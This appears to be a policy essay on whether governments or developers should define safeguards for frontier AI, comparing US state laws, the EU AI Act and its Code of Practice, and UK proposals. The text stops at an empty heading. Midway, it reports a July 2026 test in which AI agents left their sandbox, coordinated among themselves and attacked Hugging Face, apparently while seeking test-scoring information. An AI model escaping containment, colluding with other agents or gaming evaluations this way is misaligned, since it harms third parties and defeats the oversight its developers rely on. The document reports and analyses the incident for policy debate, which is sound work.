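# Should governments write the safeguard standards for frontier AI? Proposals for regulators and AI safety institutes

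## What would it mean for government to define the safeguards, and who defines them now?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and they power chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them at great expense. Around 2023, governments began to treat these models as a separate subject for regulation, out of concern that a capable enough model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack, or escape its developer's control. The American laws that followed mostly require each developer to write a plan for handling these dangers and to follow it. Legislators and officials in Brussels, London and Washington now disagree about whether a public body should decide what those plans contain.

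A safeguard, in this debate, is a measure that lowers the chance or the harm of misuse, theft or loss of control of a model. Some safeguards are built into the model. After the main training run, developers train it further to refuse requests such as help with culturing a pathogen. Other safeguards operate while the model is in use. For example, a developer may run automated monitors over customers' requests and close the accounts of people who seem to be preparing an attack. Others protect the model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can train it to stop refusing, so developers encrypt the weights and limit which employees can access them.

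These safeguards vary in strength. Refusal training may stop a casual user but fail against a persistent one, and a security programme that stops ordinary criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service. A requirement only to "have safeguards" therefore settles very little, because someone still has to decide how strong they must be.

At present, the developer defines the safeguards in a safety framework, a document it publishes that lists which risks it tests for and which safeguards it applies at each level of capability. These commitments are usually conditional. For example, if tests show that a model can give real help to someone making a chemical weapon, the developer will apply a stated set of protections before it releases the model.

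### Who could decide the content

Under self-written rules, the developer drafts the framework, publishes it and can revise it. A law may impose fines on a company that breaks its own promises, but the company still decides what to promise.

Under endorsement, industry or a mixed group of companies, academics and campaigners drafts the content, and a public body approves it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models came about in roughly this way. Under a government-set standard, a public body decides the content. Both arrangements can involve consultation, so they are easier to tell apart by what happens when companies and officials disagree. An endorsing body can refuse a draft or send it back, while a standard-setting body can write the requirement itself and enforce it.

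Who defines the safeguards has legal consequences because statutes on new technology rely heavily on open-ended words. If a law orders developers to take "reasonable" measures against theft of their weights, a company that encrypts the weights and restricts access to a hundred employees will call that reasonable, but an official worried about foreign intelligence services may not. Unless the law defines the word further, the developer decides first what it means, and a court may decide again years later, after a theft. "State of the art" has a different defect because it measures each developer against current practice in the field. When the field is a few companies, those companies set the standard through their own conduct.

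*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that EU product legislation has relied since the 1980s on separate technical standards to define what a phrase such as "sufficiently robust" requires of a manufacturer.

New York faced the same difficulty in 2025. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that the legislature passed that June required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December with a memorandum objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state then removed the duty, though it could have met the objection by having an agency specify the safeguards.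 The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses "reasonable precaution" and "due care" only in its opening findings, without defining them, and its operative sections require disclosure.

### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws on frontier developers. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

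California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, taking effect on 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. A large developer must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, how it takes account of national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The state's role shrank before the bill passed, as the successive versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. One version required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, and it let the Attorney General update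 the definition of the models covered. These provisions were gone by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not specify any safeguards.

New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks that the two states mandate as identical. The New York text lists ten items. A developer must describe in detail how it handles, for example:

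- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations it applies once it has those results;
- its use of third parties to assess both the risks and the mitigations;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- risks from its own internal use of a model, including a model's circumvention of oversight.

It must also publish, with each new model, a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved.

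The statute is precise about other matters. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. They must review their frameworks at least once a year. The legislature was willing to write numbers into law, but none of them concerns how well a safeguard must work. The thresholds in the first of those items are, in the act's words, the ones "used by the large frontier developer".

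New York's role could grow, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this rulemaking authority broad, and it is broad when it comes to requiring information. It is much less clear that a power to "implement" a disclosure statute would let the office rule that a company's refusal training is inadequate. A developer facing such a rule would have a fair argument that the office had exceeded its authority.

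Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, repeats the ten items and requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each. From 1 January 2028, it also requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. The auditor may hold no financial interest in the developer, the fee may not depend on the result, and the developer must give the auditor access to its unredacted documents. The auditor then assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the section on frameworks. The audit is a real check on whether a company keeps its commitments, but it doesn't test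 whether they are adequate. The auditor still judges the company mostly against its own framework, so a company that keeps modest commitments should pass.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have together created a de facto national compliance standard, since developers operate in all of them. That seems right for disclosure, but there is no common standard for safeguards.

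The penalties also expose a developer that makes exact, demanding commitments to a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. New York and Illinois can both fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, though these sums are small for companies of this size. The same fines apply to unpublished documents, false statements and unreported incidents, and in Illinois to a missed audit. But when it comes to the safeguards themselves, a developer can be fined only for breaking its own promises.

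### The case for taking the decision away from developers

Advocates of government-set standards point out that developers set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic built its policy around numbered "AI Safety Levels". The definitions differ as well as the names, so a model could need extra protection under one company's policy but not under another's. Each company also decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, often when a commercial launch depends on the decision.

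The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It also argues that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is a fair reading of the three state laws, though the EU's AI Act does contain a duty to mitigate. ARI alleges that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, but it does not list the episodes.

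Anthropic originally pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The New York and Illinois laws would permit such a change. A developer that materially alters its framework has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification, and neither state can reject the justification on the grounds that the new safeguards are weaker.

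A pledge that binds one company but not its rivals puts that company at a disadvantage, which gives it an excuse to abandon the pledge. A common rule would remove that excuse, at least for the companies it covers. The episode is therefore a good argument for holding every company to the same minimum standard, but a weaker argument that officials would choose the right one.

An incident in July 2026 gave the advocates a more dramatic example. Developers test a model's hacking skills inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in such a test by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about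 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents appear to have been mainly seeking information about how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely source. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days earlier.

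Containment during tests is a safeguard too, and here it failed at a company that had a published framework and a large safety staff. The state laws would have done little about it. On this point, they only require a developer to describe how it manages risk from internal use. Even the reporting duty might not have applied. In New York and Illinois, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The only other kind that qualifies is a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether the July attack qualifies. No public body had written a containment rule before the attack, though this doesn't show that an official would have written a better one than the company did.

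Meanwhile, officials have begun to intervene without a written standard. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants published rules instead, so that developers know in advance what would get a model stopped.

Developers reply that they have the knowledge, since they built the models and ran most of the tests. They also argue that a new attack method may defeat next year a safeguard that an agency requires today. ARI agrees that the deep technical expertise is inside the companies, and wants it to inform the rules while government keeps the final say.

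### Where the idea came from, and who might do the job

The best-known early statement of the proposal is a 2023 paper by Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft who were writing for themselves, not their employers. They argued that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use, and models spread through theft, leaks or imitation to people who ignore the safeguards.

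Their remedy had three parts: a process for setting safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement. For enforcement, they considered licences and a supervisory authority that could issue fines. A licence to deploy would work somewhat like drug approval, with the developer showing compliance before release. A licence to develop could require protection against theft during training. They thought licensing was right only for the highest-risk activities and warned that it could overburden developers of the systems that existed in 2023.

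The paper is more cautious about who should write the standards than its reputation suggests. It proposes that experts, academics, companies and consumer representatives draft them, with government "potentially" coordinating, and expects the standards to become law over time. Government's role would be closer to endorsing the standards than writing them. The paper also does not specify which agency should supervise, and it acknowledges that a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist.

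California came close to creating a public body for part of this work in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" against critical harms. Early drafts placed a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The version that passed replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations on audits and on which models the law covered, along with guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have been required to consider that guidance, though not to follow it. Still, a government body would have been responsible for saying what reasonable care meant. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later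 he signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, which has no such board. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

Current proposals mostly rely on existing bodies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests and researches models but has no regulatory powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It tests models by agreement with their developers and issues voluntary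 guidance.

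## What can the EU AI Office require, and how much of it did the Office write?

Of these bodies, the EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, and order extra protections or the model's removal from the European market. But independent experts, not the Office, wrote the detailed account of what a frontier developer should do. They consulted the companies and others at length, and the Commission then judged the account adequate. The Commission also has two powers to write its own general rules for these models, but there is no public sign that it has used either.

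### What the Act demands

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. National authorities enforce it for most AI products, but the Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service. Companies that place these models on the market, which the Act calls providers, must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

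Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this category, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
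- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

The second duty, which the three American state laws lack, means a provider in Europe can break the law even if it has kept every promise in its own framework. However, the article does not specify how far the provider must reduce the risk or which attackers its security must withstand.

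Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards organisations draft at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator would start by assuming it complies. A provider that uses neither must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. So far, providers have mostly relied on the code.

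### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with Article 55. Independent experts prepared the text in consultation with many parties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office* puts the number of stakeholders at more than 1,000. The AI Office appointed the experts to chair working groups and ran the process. The experts responsible for the Safety and Security chapter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung. Anderljung was lead author of the 2023 paper on frontier regulation, which had recommended much the same division of labour.

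Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers of AI models to participate in drawing up a code, while campaign groups, academics and independent experts "may support the process". Providers commented on successive drafts and attended separate workshops with the chairs. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in spring 2025 that these workshops gave the largest companies privileged access.

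Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected to the third draft, in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their complaint that assessing and mitigating certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The letter is good evidence that the text became weaker on these points, but poorer evidence that lobbying was the cause, since the experts may have decided on their own that nobody could yet measure such risks well.

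The Commission presents the Code as a voluntary tool that neither replaces the law nor exempts anyone from it. This answers only part of the complaint, because a company that helps define the usual way to comply also influences what the regulator comes to regard as normal. But the industry did not get everything it wanted. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

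Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI did sign the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A signature does not protect a company from enforcement. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, states that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The practical benefit of signing is lighter supervision. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that, under Commission guidelines, signatories receive more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and more detailed ones.

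### What the Code says about acceptable risk

The commitment on acceptable risk illustrates how much the experts settled. A signatory must write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must strengthen its safeguards, or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

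This is a much fuller procedure than any American state requires, but the Code does not specify where the tiers should lie or how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose two developers write tiers for biological weapons. The first sets its critical tier where a model gives useful help to a biology student. The second sets it where a model can guide a trained virologist to a new pathogen. Both tiers describe measurable capabilities. A model that could help the student but not the virologist would need further protection at the first company, while the second could release it with its existing safeguards. Both developers would have followed the steps in the Code.

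The AI Office could reject the second developer's reasoning as inadequate, which New York State officials could not do. A signatory to the Code has to justify its criteria and give the Office its framework and a report on each model. But the Office would be judging one company at a time, and the Code contains no threshold for it to cite.

The security commitment is similar. Each signatory names the attackers its protections are meant to stop, and the list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, company insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. Whether a foreign intelligence service belongs on the list therefore depends, at least at first, on what the company expects.

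The Code goes further than the Act on outside testing. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it. It is the Code that requires independent evaluators, with exceptions. If the Commission interprets the Act in light of the Code, the experts' text will gain legal force that no legislature voted for, which Meta would have good reason to contest.

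### Could the Commission write the rules itself?

The original Act let the Commission strengthen a code by formally endorsing it, without rewriting it. Under the old Article 56(6), which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under an existing law, in this case after a vote by a committee of member states' representatives.

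The Digital Omnibus deleted that option, on the grounds that a code with so little legal effect did not need an act to approve it. The Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the European AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. It publishes its assessment and must keep monitoring how well the code works. The Commission had already found the Code adequate in August 2025, under the earlier wording.

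The amendment left in place a stronger power in Article 56(9). If nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may lay down "common rules" for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. In *Article 56*, the date applies only to the first condition, so the natural reading is that the Commission could still use the power after a finding of inadequacy. The Omnibus also gives the Commission a matching power over the rules for labelling AI-generated content, so the legislators of 2026 evidently saw some value in such a fallback.

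Common rules would be a standard set fully by government. Officials would draft them, the member states' committee would vote on them, and they would bind Meta as much as Anthropic. They could state, for example, which capabilities require which level of security. But the Commission would first have to declare the code inadequate, even though it commissioned and accepted the code and has promoted it for over a year. The rules would also have to implement the Act's existing duties, so they could not cover conduct that the Act leaves out.

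The other route is Article 41, which lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", or detailed technical requirements, covering the duties on general-purpose models as well as those on high-risk products. The Commission must first ask the standards organisations for a harmonised standard, and it may act only if they refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something unsatisfactory. Even then, a provider may depart from the specifications if it can show that its own solution is at least equivalent. This route avoids an embarrassing verdict on the Code, but it would probably take years.

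### What officials can order for a single model

The remaining powers apply to one provider at a time, and Christoph describes them as a sequence of increasingly intrusive steps. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. For an evaluation, the Office can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, selected by the Commission, who can warn the Office that a model poses a specific risk. The Office can also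 appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation, but the panel has no power to set standards.

This power made the Commission much less dependent on what companies chose to offer. In May 2026, OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission still needs somewhere to test the models. In September it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

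Article 93 lets officials decide on a safeguard. The Commission may require a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require mitigation only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If an evaluation found that a few hours' work could defeat a model's refusals on pathogens, the Commission could order the provider to correct this, and the Commission would then have to decide how much resistance was enough. The order would bind only that provider, though its competitors would surely study it.

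The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. If the Commission obtained similar commitments from several developers, it would have something close to a common standard without writing a general rule. But the Commission and the developers would negotiate the terms privately, and the commitments would not bind a company that never faced a case.

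Article 101 backs these requirements with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to companies that refuse to provide information or access, because Article 101 lists these refusals alongside the other infringements under a single limit. Mondaq reports this correctly, but Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusals.

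| Power | What officials can specify | Whom it covers | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a code (Article 56(6)) | Whether the code is adequate, but not its wording | Providers that rely on the code | Code found adequate in August 2025 |
| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | How providers must carry out their duties, including safeguards | All providers | No known use |
| Common specifications (Article 41) | Detailed technical requirements | All providers, unless they show an equivalent | No known use for these models |
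| Information requests (Article 91) | Which information to supply | One provider | Used since August 2026 |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | What to test, and the access needed | One model | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | One model | None announced |
| Fines (Article 101) | The size of the fine | One provider | None announced |

### Enforcement since August 2026

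The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm also cites an AI Office document in which the Office states that it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal discussions with a provider. The Office would use its formal powers if these discussions did not resolve its concerns.

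The hacking incidents of July probably shortened that gentle phase. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials who said that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. On 31 July, the officials were already considering a more formal follow-up.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and so was in a position to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong, because Borak reported on 26 August that the Office had already sent requests to more than 30 companies (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission made its public statement on 1 September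 (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. The first, on safety, asked about the security of models, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor their models once on the market. The second, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal dialogues. Several news reports apply the figure of 30 to the safety questions too. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. He also reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which suggests they took the lighter of the two available forms, the other being a request by formal decision.

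The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the broadcaster Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen argued that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

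On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to the two companies alone. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Office asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

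Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents can produce little information about incidents the developer has not noticed, so it depends on monitoring, a safeguard whose required quality nobody has defined.

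The Office was still analysing the answers to its first questions at that point. Virkkunen said a formal investigation was possible but did not announce one.

### Does the Act reach tests before release?

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the July incidents, which happened during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, drawing on Euronews, reports that legal experts think the Act does not apply to these incidents, while a Commission official maintains that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

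The experts have the stronger argument on the wording, at least for unreleased models. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. An escape that the developer never planned fits that definition badly, even though the attack on Hugging Face's live systems took place in the real world. The Commission's argument from the law's purpose is stronger than its argument from the wording, because a law against loss of control would be of little use if it began to apply only after the most dangerous experiments were over. Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen has also argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

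The exemption covers only what happens before release, so the provider of a model that was already on sale when it was retested already owes the duties in Article 55. Whether those duties applied in each incident therefore depends largely on which models were involved, and the November questions cover this point.

The Code partly avoids this problem because its signatories agreed to judge whether risks are acceptable before they proceed with development as well as before release. They may therefore have promised more than the Act can compel. But if the exemption applies, the Commission could not use common rules under Article 56(9) to impose a containment standard on tests of unreleased models. The legislature would have to change the Act first.

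### What enforcement could lead to

Outside groups are pressing the Commission to make fuller use of its existing powers. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask the Commission to follow up its requests with "the full escalation ladder, from evaluations to market removal and fines". Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. These demands are about enforcing the existing Act and Code, and do not ask the Commission for new rules.

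The answers to the November questions could still lead the Commission to consider new rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, and both lost control of models during tests. If they broke their commitments, the Commission can proceed against them under Articles 93 and 101. If they kept their commitments and the incidents happened anyway, it is much harder to argue that the Code is adequate. The Commission must find the Code inadequate before it can write common rules.

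## What would the British proposals let a regulator decide?

British officials have none of the powers that the EU AI Office gained in August. AISI can test new models only if their developers agree, and it advises ministers on what it finds. No UK statute sets safeguards for frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to a model before release, or that anything will be done if AISI and the developer disagree about its safety. For example, if AISI found that someone could get past a model's refusals on pathogens with a few hours' work, the developer could still release the model the next day.

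MPs, peers and campaigners want a regulator that could stop such a launch. Their plans differ on whether ministers or the regulator would decide how safe a model has to be. The government has so far only added a clause to a cybersecurity bill, and that clause would mainly help officials investigate incidents caused by AI systems.

### The bill that ministers promised

Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed in November 2023 to submit their models to governments for evaluation before release. A year later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would bring in a law within the next year to make such agreements binding, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025).

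That bill would have let the companies decide most of the content of the standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper by a think tank that had consulted industry, academics and campaign groups, describes the government's plan at the time to make existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The commitments included a pledge by 16 companies, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to set out thresholds for intolerable risk. A law that held each company to its own threshold would have worked much like California's SB 53.

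The institute wanted more flexibility than that. It recommended that Parliament delegate thresholds, evaluation metrics and rules on model access to competent authorities rather than set them in the statute. It thought Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and that ministers could hold interim powers.

No bill followed. Anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* in early 2025 that ministers were holding one back to please the Trump administration, Jackson reports. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers raised AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and to AISI's research. By September the government had still made no progress on a bill under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

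### The Commons committee would have ministers set the limits

The November report comes from a select committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise a government department and can recommend laws but not make them. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that the Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October as it finished its inquiry. Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models. But SCL, an association for technology lawyers, reports that the evidence showed companies applied different safety thresholds and each judged whether its own systems met them.

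The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes dividing the work between three bodies. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting requirements. The Committee says decisions about the risks and "the safeguards required to manage them" must ultimately rest with government. The government would therefore fully set the standard, whereas in the EU a developer that follows the Code of Practice still defines its own risk tiers and then justifies them to the AI Office.

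Suppose ministers decided that no model on sale in Britain may give a biology graduate substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. AISI could measure how much help a model gives and how long a skilled tester needs to get past its refusals. The regulator could then block a model that failed. But someone would first have to decide whether refusals must hold for ten hours or a hundred. If ministers didn't, the regulator would have to decide in its first case, and would then be writing part of the standard it was supposed to enforce.

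Missing definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds come first among the ten gaps that the Committee identifies. It leaves the actual levels to ministers. Its recommendations on the regulator's powers are more concrete, and SCL sets them out:

- **Independent verification.** The regulator could require outside checks of a developer's safety claims, and the developer would have to give the evaluators "meaningful access".
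- **Evidence before release.** Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their claims in a safety assessment, which someone independent would scrutinise. A material change in the system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.
- **Power to stop.** The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control.

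A British evaluator would check whether a company's claims about its model are true, which is more demanding than the audits in Illinois, where the auditor mostly checks whether a company has followed its own framework. But a company can truthfully describe a weak safeguard, so verification would be much more useful once ministers had set a limit to verify against. A lot would also depend on which systems the law designated as high-risk.

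The power to pause training and testing would go further than the EU's Act. The Act exempts research before release, which has left lawyers arguing about the July incidents. The Committee says safeguards must apply while developers are still building a system. It also wants compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, protection for whistleblowers, and stronger safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse, mainly open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

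The MPs also propose a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, along with clearer liability and routes to redress for people harmed by AI. The duty is as open-ended as the "reasonable care" in California's vetoed SB 1047, but a court could judge a developer's conduct against the limits set by ministers.

The case for giving these decisions to ministers is that the public can hold them responsible. How much pandemic risk to accept for how much economic growth is a political question, and testers have no special authority to answer it. But ministers also have to manage relations with Washington and attract investment, and if Jackson's sources were right, those concerns have already delayed one AI bill. Ministers could relax a limit before a trade negotiation. The Committee partly anticipates this by asking, SCL reports, that Parliament, companies and the public be able to see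 who chose each limit, what evidence supported the choice and how to challenge it.

It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The current session runs into 2027, so even if ministers agree, the bill could not create the regulator before then. The government, which by convention has two months to reply, has not yet published a response.

### Regulators that would write the rules themselves

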